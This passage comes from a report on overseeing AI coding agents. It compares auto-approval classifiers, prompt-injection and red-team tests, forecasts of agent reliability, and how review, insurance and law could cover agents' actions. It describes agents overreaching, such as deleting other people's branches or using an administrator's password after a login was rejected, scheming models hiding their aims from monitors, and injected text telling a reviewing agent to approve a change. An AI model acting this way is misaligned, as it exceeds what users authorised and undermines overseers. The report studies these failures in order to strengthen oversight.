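Independent researchers have reported much weaker results, though on deliberately difficult tests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a cluster, restart services or remove stored files. The requests left some doubt about what the user had authorized, and many of the targets the agent was supposed to leave alone belonged to other people.

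Auto mode allowed 115 of the agent's 142 unsafe actions, or 81.0 percent. Some of these never reached the classifier because auto mode doesn't review certain file edits, which made up 36.8 percent of all the actions that changed something. The classifier allowed 70.3 percent of the unsafe actions it reviewed and blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones. The agent completed 32.8 percent of the tasks safely under auto mode, compared with 29.7 percent with permission checks off.

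Ji and colleagues say their miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Their simulated systems also kept records in files inside the project folder, which real clusters rarely do, so the share of unreviewed actions is probably unusually high. The result is still worrying, because Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block include an agent that guessed which job its user wanted to cancel and another that issued a command to delete branches after a vague request.

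*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, found a modest benefit from auto mode. It used 682 programming tasks in which an agent could cause a specific harm, such as leaking a credential or deleting data. Harm occurred in 14.8 percent of tasks under auto mode and 19.7 percent without any approval step. But neither the agent nor the classifier used an Anthropic model. Also, only the auto mode runs took place inside Claude Code, so its other features could account for part of the difference.

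The choice of agent mattered more than the choice of approver. Without approval, a different model caused harm in 52.7 percent of the same tasks. On a second set of tasks, which involved concealed harm, the harm rate was 62.7 percent with auto mode and 71.6 percent without approval.

Wu, Chen and colleagues also built an alternative called Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated environment and then gives the approver a short report of what it did. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier, with the same models and still inside Claude Code, harm on the 682 tasks fell from 14.8 to 10.0 percent. This suggests that some of the misses come from a lack of evidence, not only poor judgment. Caper cannot undo effects that leave the isolated environment, so they turned off its network access.

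They did not test Auto-review, because most of the harms in their tasks would occur inside Codex's sandbox and never reach its reviewer. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, did test it in a comparison that Anthropic commissioned, running 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Auto-review reduced the share of successful attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 percent. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but even with permission checks off, only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The test is therefore stronger evidence that Auto-review blocks attacks than that auto mode does.

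Anthropic also hired the safety company Apollo Research to attack auto mode. After Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Part of that retest used attacks Anthropic had never received, so the improvement went beyond fixing known examples.

Both products have changed since the main tests. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default, while OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly after Trajectory Labs tested it. Miss rates may be lower now than in the spring, but we can't tell by how much from the spring results.

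### Whose interests the rules protect

The rules mainly protect the user and the user's organization. Anthropic lets organizations list the code repositories, storage locations and internet domains they trust so that auto mode's classifier stops blocking routine internal work. OpenAI lets companies replace part of Auto-review's policy with their own. Auto-review may also approve a risky action if the user explicitly asks for it, and a clear statement from the user can remove many of auto mode's blocks.

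One of the strictest rules in auto mode is that the classifier should never approve sending the customer's code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The scale Anthropic used for the flagged sessions similarly emphasizes the customer's property, and its example of the worst harm is leaking a company's entire source code. The comparison counted only harm that the user had not explicitly requested, so harm an agent did to a stranger on its user's orders would not have counted against either mode.

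Auto mode gives outsiders some protection. It blocks an agent from putting personal data, such as someone's email address, into a public code discussion unless the user has specifically authorized it. It also blocks an agent from deleting a lasting record that the agent did not create and the user did not name. Applied to Andrew's gym booking, that rule might have saved the stranger's place on the waiting list. But if Andrew had told the agent to remove that person, his instruction might have lifted the block. The rules protect outsiders much better from an agent that exceeds its user's wishes than from a user who doesn't care about other people.

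### Where the developers advise caution

OpenAI warns customers not to treat Auto-review as protection against scheming. Trębacz and colleagues explain that it evaluates individual requests to act outside the sandbox, and that a model deliberately hiding its aims requires other monitoring, including monitoring of its written reasoning. The 90.3 percent result applies to accidental overreach, not to sabotage. OpenAI doesn't rely on Auto-review alone for its own work. Its *Running Codex safely* describes a mandatory sandbox and a network policy that blocks some destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

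Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March, it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who was carefully approving every action by hand. But it also found that testers refused few dangerous commands, and an inattentive reviewer would add little protection. Human review makes more sense for a few important actions that the reviewer understands and has time to examine.

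Customers can also combine the two methods, because auto mode still prompts users about any command that their own rules single out. Automation may even make the remaining prompts easier to review well. In OpenAI's snapshot, employees would have faced 720 requests under manual approval, but the agent asked them only three times. The experiments on rare targets suggest that people pay more attention when a larger share of what they check is dangerous. Nobody appears to have tested this with permission prompts, and users who run several agents at once may be too busy to give even three requests much thought.

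Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who usually runs three or four sessions in auto mode and checks on them when necessary. When Claude reviews a pull request on his behalf, he switches back to manual approval and reads each review before it goes out, because this work affects other teams. His extra care benefits other people, but they are colleagues who can contact him if something goes wrong.

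## What happens when agents no longer need commercial review

Automated approval already lets customers stop checking most of an agent's individual actions. As agents become more reliable, customers will have less reason to check the finished work too, and whatever safety oversight comes with that checking will shrink. How soon this happens depends on how quickly agents become reliable at tasks longer than the ones customers order.

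### Projecting the band forward

With the smaller of the two gaps used earlier ($r = 5$), an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours has a 99 percent horizon of about 8 minutes. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 99 percent horizon keeps growing at that rate, the number of months it needs to reach a task of length $T$ is

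$$m = 3.6 \times \log_2 \frac{T}{8 \text{ minutes}}$$

The horizon grows from 8 minutes to an 8-hour working day, a factor of 60, after 5.9 doublings, or about 21 months. It reaches a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, after 10.3 doublings, or about 37 months.

| Date | 99% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 8 minutes | 27 hours |
| August 2028 | 8 hours | 1,620 hours (about 10 working months) |
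| December 2029 | 167 hours | 33,800 hours (about 17 working years) |

By August 2028, the band would run from one working day to ten working months. Agents would still need checking on tasks of that length, but few customers hand over ten months of work as a single job. Most bug fixes, short reports and routine analyses would fall below the band.

Many customers could stop paying for review even sooner, because 99 percent reliability is a demanding standard. In the earlier worked example, review cost more than it saved once the agent failed less than 10 percent of the time. The relevant measure for that customer is the 90 percent horizon, which is about 2.1 hours now and would reach a working day in about seven months, around June 2027.

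### How far the dates could move

The projection assumes that the 99 percent horizon grows as fast as the 50 percent horizon. METR expects this to be roughly true, because its 50 and 80 percent horizons have followed very similar trends. But METR reads both from the same fitted curve, so the similarity is fairly weak evidence about the 99 percent horizon.

A wider gap between the horizons would delay the dates. If $r = 10$, the 99 percent horizon is 47 seconds today and would take 33 months to reach a working day. Each doubling of $r$ makes the 99 percent horizon about ten times shorter, so it has to double 3.3 more times, which takes about a year at the current pace.

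Growth could also slow. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about 131 days for models released since 2023 and 196 days over the whole record. The table shows how many months after November 2026 the 99 percent horizon would reach each length.

| Doubling time | Working day, r = 5 | Working month, r = 5 | Working day, r = 10 | Working month, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 21 | 37 | 33 | 49 |
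| 131 days | 25 | 44 | 40 | 59 |
| 196 days | 38 | 66 | 60 | 88 |

Errors in the human task times affect the 21-month figure less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, which would shift the 21-month figure by about two months. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the true doubling time could be different.

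Progress may also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR originally extrapolated that the 50 percent horizon would reach a working month in 2030, but at the November pace it would do so in under ten months.

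The 99 percent horizon could grow quickly at first. At a steady pace, it would take about seven months to go from 8 minutes to 30, but it could take much less if, as Nguyen and Fithian found, tasks in that range are nearly equal in difficulty for AI.

A more serious doubt is whether horizons measured on tests apply to the jobs people give agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. One extrapolation from METR's chart put the 80 percent horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, about 9 minutes. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

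That extrapolation is far more optimistic than METR's results, which put the *50* percent horizon at 27 hours. With $r = 5$, METR's figure implies an 80 percent horizon of 5.4 hours, which is still 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Starting from 12 minutes and using the same ratio, the 99 percent horizon for OpenAI's internal work would be about 17 seconds. Even if that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would take more than three years to reach a working day.

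Some real requests are vague or impossible, which lowers the success rate no matter how capable the agent is. Naam's comparison is therefore a little unfair to the agents, but the customer still needs somebody to notice when a job goes wrong. So for ordinary office work, the later dates in the table seem more plausible to plan around than the earlier ones.

The dates would also differ by type of work. METR found similar growth outside software, so the 40- to 100-fold gap for operating a computer by sight would put that work 19 to 24 months behind software.

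### What less review does to oversight

Suppose reviewers catch 20 percent of the harms in the work they see, as in the earlier example, and customers review 90 percent of tasks. If harms are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed work, reviewers catch 18 percent of all harms. If customers cut review to 10 percent of tasks, reviewers catch 2 percent. In a million tasks with one harm per thousand, reviewers would catch 20 harms instead of 180.

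Reviewers were already missing most harms, so this ninefold drop in the share they catch raises the share that gets through by only about a fifth, from 82 to 98 percent. If better agents caused 16 percent fewer harms per task, about as many harms per task would get through as before.

Cutting review would let through more additional harm if the review were better at catching it. If reviewers also read the agents' logs and caught 70 percent of harms in the work they saw, the same cut in coverage would raise the share of harms that get through from 37 to 93 percent. Agents would then have to cause 60 percent fewer harms per task to offset the increase.

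Agents that complete more tasks will probably make fewer honest mistakes about how far an action reaches. Overeagerness may not decline as much, since an agent that is good at getting past obstacles may also be good at getting past a rejected login. The number of tasks could also grow quickly once firms no longer pay people to check them. If it grew tenfold, from one million to ten million in the example, the number of harms that get through would rise from 820 to 9,800, unless each task became much safer.

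Less review would also leave developers with fewer real cases to learn from. If people caught one ninth as many harms, a collection like the 52 overeager actions that Anthropic used to test auto mode would take nine times as long to assemble, unless automated monitors supplied the rest. The loss of these cases could matter more in the long run than the harms reviewers would have stopped, because a developer can use one well-documented case to improve an agent for every customer.

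How much harm reviewers catch depends heavily on which tasks customers still check. If the remaining 10 percent of tasks contained half of all the harm, reviewers would still catch 10 percent of it. Changes to live systems might be among those tasks, since they can harm the customer as well as outsiders. But customers would mainly keep reviewing work where a mistake could seriously harm them, so they would not check a minor bug fix during which an agent read strangers' records.

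Customers may also stop reviewing at the wrong time, because they don't know their agent's true failure rate. After 100 successes in a row, that rate could still be as high as 3 percent. A cautious firm might keep checking one task in ten to see whether its agent had become less reliable, for instance after an update. Reliably detecting a rise in failures from 1 to 3 percent takes about 760 reviewed tasks before the change and another 760 after it, by the sample-size formula used earlier. A firm that runs 20 tasks a day and checks two of them would need 380 working days to collect each set.

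So far, at least some people have responded to better agents by reviewing their work more, as in the GitHub projects that Agarwal and colleagues tracked until February 2026. Agents improved a lot over that period, but perhaps not so much that review stopped being commercially worthwhile. The projects may also have started using agents for more important code.

### Why customers might keep paying

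Longer jobs could offset the projected improvement in agents, because on METR's curve the chance of failure depends only on how long the task is relative to the agent's horizon. But for agents to fail as often as they do now, and for reviewers to have as much reason to check them, customers would have to double the length of their jobs every 3.6 months. A customer who orders two-hour jobs today would have to order three-week jobs by August 2028 and 15-month jobs by the end of 2029.

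Some companies will order much longer jobs, since agents make ambitious projects cheaper. But ordering more work doesn't necessarily make a job longer. METR points out that solving a thousand one-hour math problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. Likewise, a company that gives an agent a year's worth of support tickets has not moved into the band.

Projects that take months usually involve working with other people, which METR's tests leave out. METR wrote in a January note that it is unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a job alone or would still need a manager's feedback. If agents need that feedback, managers will see unfinished work, and some will notice overreach before the project ends. If they don't, one review at the end might have to cover months of commands, and a reviewer of the finished product would see an even smaller fraction of what the agent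 did.

Another reason to keep paying for review is that the remaining failures may be harder to fix. According to METR's note, an agent that needs half as many human interventions "will probably fail in more complex ways", so each intervention will take more labor. In the customer's review rule, a larger loss from each failure can offset a lower failure rate. Suppose the failure rate falls from 10 to 1 percent while the cost of relying on a failure rises from \$500 to \$5,000. Review that detects 80 percent of failures still saves the customer \$40 per task. But complex failures probably take longer to find as well as to fix, so the review may no longer cost only \$40.

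More labor on failures would help oversight in one respect, because an engineer investigating a failed job will often read its log and may discover that the agent also used a password it shouldn't have. But nobody has a similar reason to read the log of a job that succeeded, like the one in the invoice example.

Review could also move from finished work to plans. Claude Code users already read and often reject plans, and customers would have a selfish reason to read the plan for a three-week job, because an early mistake could waste all three weeks. The plan could also list the systems the agent expects to use, and the customer could turn that list into access rules that trigger an alert when the agent logs in to any other system. These alerts would catch some overreach that a person reading the plan could not predict, though customers would have a weaker selfish reason to set them up than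 to read the plan.

### The case for ending human code review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that software teams should now stop requiring people to inspect most code. The position paper, published in June, presents no new data. Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, lists four goals of code review: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge among colleagues and keeping the team aware of changes. He thinks agents can now meet all four more cheaply than people, who at large organizations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review.

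He considers having people approve code written by agents a "dead end". Agents produce changes faster than anyone can read them, so the queue grows and reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. He wants a separate agent to review each change and call in a person when it is uncertain or when the change's risk exceeds a set threshold. People would still make the final decision on high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

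Monperrus's evidence is uneven. For the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code, he cites a 2015 paper about Microsoft, which isn't evidence of how people review the work of today's agents. The silent defects that people missed in *Looks Fine to Me* would have been better evidence. He also describes agents' reviews as "deterministic", although language models often give different answers to the same prompt. He notes that the best agents resolve over 80 percent of the real software issues in a standard benchmark, which is impressive, but somebody or something still has to catch the failures.

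Monperrus takes seriously the objection that similar models writing and reviewing code may have the same blind spots. He suggests requiring approval from several reviewing agents, ideally based on different models. Three reviewers that each miss 10 percent of problems would together miss only one in a thousand if their misses were independent, but could miss nearly 10 percent if they tended to overlook the same things. A malicious change could also contain text that instructs the reviewing agent to approve it. Monperrus accepts that nobody has a complete defense against this and that human reviewers don't have the same weakness.

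The more important gap for safety oversight is that none of the four goals concerns what an agent did while writing the code. A team could adopt his proposal in full and get better code without learning that the agent had borrowed a password. His reviewing agent would have the complete files, tests, documentation and history of the code, but he doesn't mention giving it the record of the writing agent's session. Adding that record would be fairly simple, and an agent could read all of it far more quickly than a person. But the team would still have to want the agent to check it for signs of harm as well as bugs.

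He also considers changes that are technically correct but wrong for other reasons, such as one that collects data about users in a way they would not expect. He thinks people should look for these problems when planning software and when monitoring it after release, not in code review. This division is reasonable, but it works only if someone pays for the monitoring.

### Agents with an employee's permissions

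OpenAI would eventually like to remove many of the checks on individual actions as well. Trębacz and colleagues write that the aim should be to trust agents with "the same level of permissions as employees". They stress that such trust is not yet justified and put the idea under a heading about the far future, though they add in a footnote that this could mean late 2026.

The comparison with employees is helpful up to a point. Companies don't approve every command an engineer types. They can work this way partly because an employee who misuses customer data may lose their job or face prosecution. An agent has no career to protect, so companies would have to rely more on access limits and logs. These controls also let companies investigate an employee afterwards, and they would be just as necessary for investigating an agent.

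Broader permissions could also make overreach harder to notice. In the invoice example, the rejected login and the use of an administrator's password would both stand out in a log. An agent with an engineer's access might be able to open the customer database with its own login. It could then read the same several thousand records without triggering a review, and the only sign of trouble would be that the task didn't require so many.

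### Who else would pay

Developers are the most likely to take over this oversight, because they can build a monitor once and run it for every customer. They also have commercial reasons to monitor agents, since an agent that wrecks one company's database will frighten other companies, and a developer that finds the cause can prevent the same failure elsewhere. OpenAI already monitors nearly all of its own coding agents' traffic, and Anthropic pays for the computing behind auto mode's checks for many subscribers.

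But developers can't monitor everything, partly because customers sometimes have good reasons to stop them from keeping records. For example, METR tests open models only through providers that can run them without storing data, so that its private test tasks don't leak. Anyone can also download an open model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see what it does. Developers' monitoring is therefore least useful for overseeing the customers who value privacy most and those who don't want anyone watching.

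A developer also has an interest in concluding that its product is safe, so outside checks of its monitoring are valuable. METR has tried to defeat the internal monitoring systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. Such tests can show whether a monitor works, but they don't provide the staff or computing needed to run it every day.

Insurers could require customers to keep logs, limit agents' access or audit a sample of finished tasks. An insurer that has to pay for deleted databases would gain from demanding these controls, even if the customer did not see the need. But many insurers are now excluding AI losses from business liability policies, as Lucas reported, and an insurer that has excluded a loss has no reason to pay to prevent it. Insurance also does little about harms that nobody traces to an agent, because those never lead to a claim.

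Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff. Donors pay for part of this work, and developers supply access and computing. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR saw a good deal of private evidence and freely published its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could help competitors move faster. METR could still disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

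That assessment covered how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, not what agents do in customers' systems. METR has also investigated the agents' behavior in the break-in at Hugging Face, so outside assessors can examine what agents did in a particular case. But there are too few assessors to examine customers' ordinary work, and customers would have to agree to let them see it. They may be most useful for checking whether developers' monitors work and whether anyone responds to the alerts.

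### What the law requires

A law could require someone to pay for oversight. The three measures that people often mention in this context require quite different things.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has the main duties | Must someone review what agents do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027 | Providers of the system, with related duties for organizations that use it | People must be able to oversee the system in use, but mostly need not review each action |
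| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large developers of frontier models | No, the audits are of the developer |
| US SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers of frontier models | No general duty to review customers' agents |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring oversight of an agent's actions. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, monitor them and stop them. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk uses, the article does not require a person to approve each action or read the log afterwards.

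The EU has also delayed some of its AI rules. A July 2026 regulation amended the AI Act (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*) and set a new schedule for the sections on high-risk systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For stand-alone systems, those sections now start to apply in December 2027 instead of August 2026. Parts of the high-risk framework will not apply until 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

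Most of the agents in this report would fall outside Article 14. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count, while one that fixes a rounding error in invoices usually would not, even if it had access to a database of personal records. The law classifies systems mainly by what people use them for, but an agent's side effects can extend well beyond that use.

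In July, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315. The law made Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to regulate large AI developers' safety practices and the first of the three to require annual independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Each developer hires an outside auditor to check whether it is complying. Developers' published safety frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the developers' own use of their models, among other topics, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The law also protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

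None of this requires anyone to check what an agent did in a customer's database. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). But a developer can report only the incidents it knows about, and it will learn of fewer if customers review less and it can't see their logs. The audits could still help indirectly, for instance if a developer commits in its framework to monitoring its agents and the auditor checks that it does.

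The SAFE AI Act would create stronger incentives if Congress passed it. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Like the Illinois law, it would direct official scrutiny at developers, but the liability would also give developers their own reason to look at agents' actions. In the earlier worked example, a \$60 trace audit prevented \$500 of expected harm to outsiders. A developer that expected to pay for more than 12 percent of such harm would save money by buying the audit, even though the customer would gain nothing from it. As with customers' liability, this incentive covers only harms that someone can trace back to the agent.

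### When required oversight gives false assurance

Legislators could go further and require a person to review agents' actions. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, gives reasons to doubt that this would help much. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and overriding only its bad recommendations. The policies still make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, because officials can point to the person in charge of checking it. Agencies and vendors can then avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

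Green was writing about tools such as risk scores, where an official sees one recommendation at a time. His argument probably applies more strongly to agents, which can take hundreds of actions in a single task. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If this had been real work and a law had required their approval, the company could have blamed them for the damage.

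Green and Monperrus agree that mandatory human review often provides little assurance. Monperrus would hand most of the work to other agents, while Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. The agency could not meet these requirements just by adding an approval button.

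His demand for evidence would apply equally to automated oversight. Before relying on a human or model reviewer, a company could plant unauthorized logins, deletions and false reports among its agents' ordinary tasks and measure how many the reviewer catches. A regulator could require the company to publish the detection and false-alarm rates, and to repeat the test whenever it changes the agent or the reviewer. Such testing would cost much less than having people approve everything, and it would show when a reviewer's approval was worthless.
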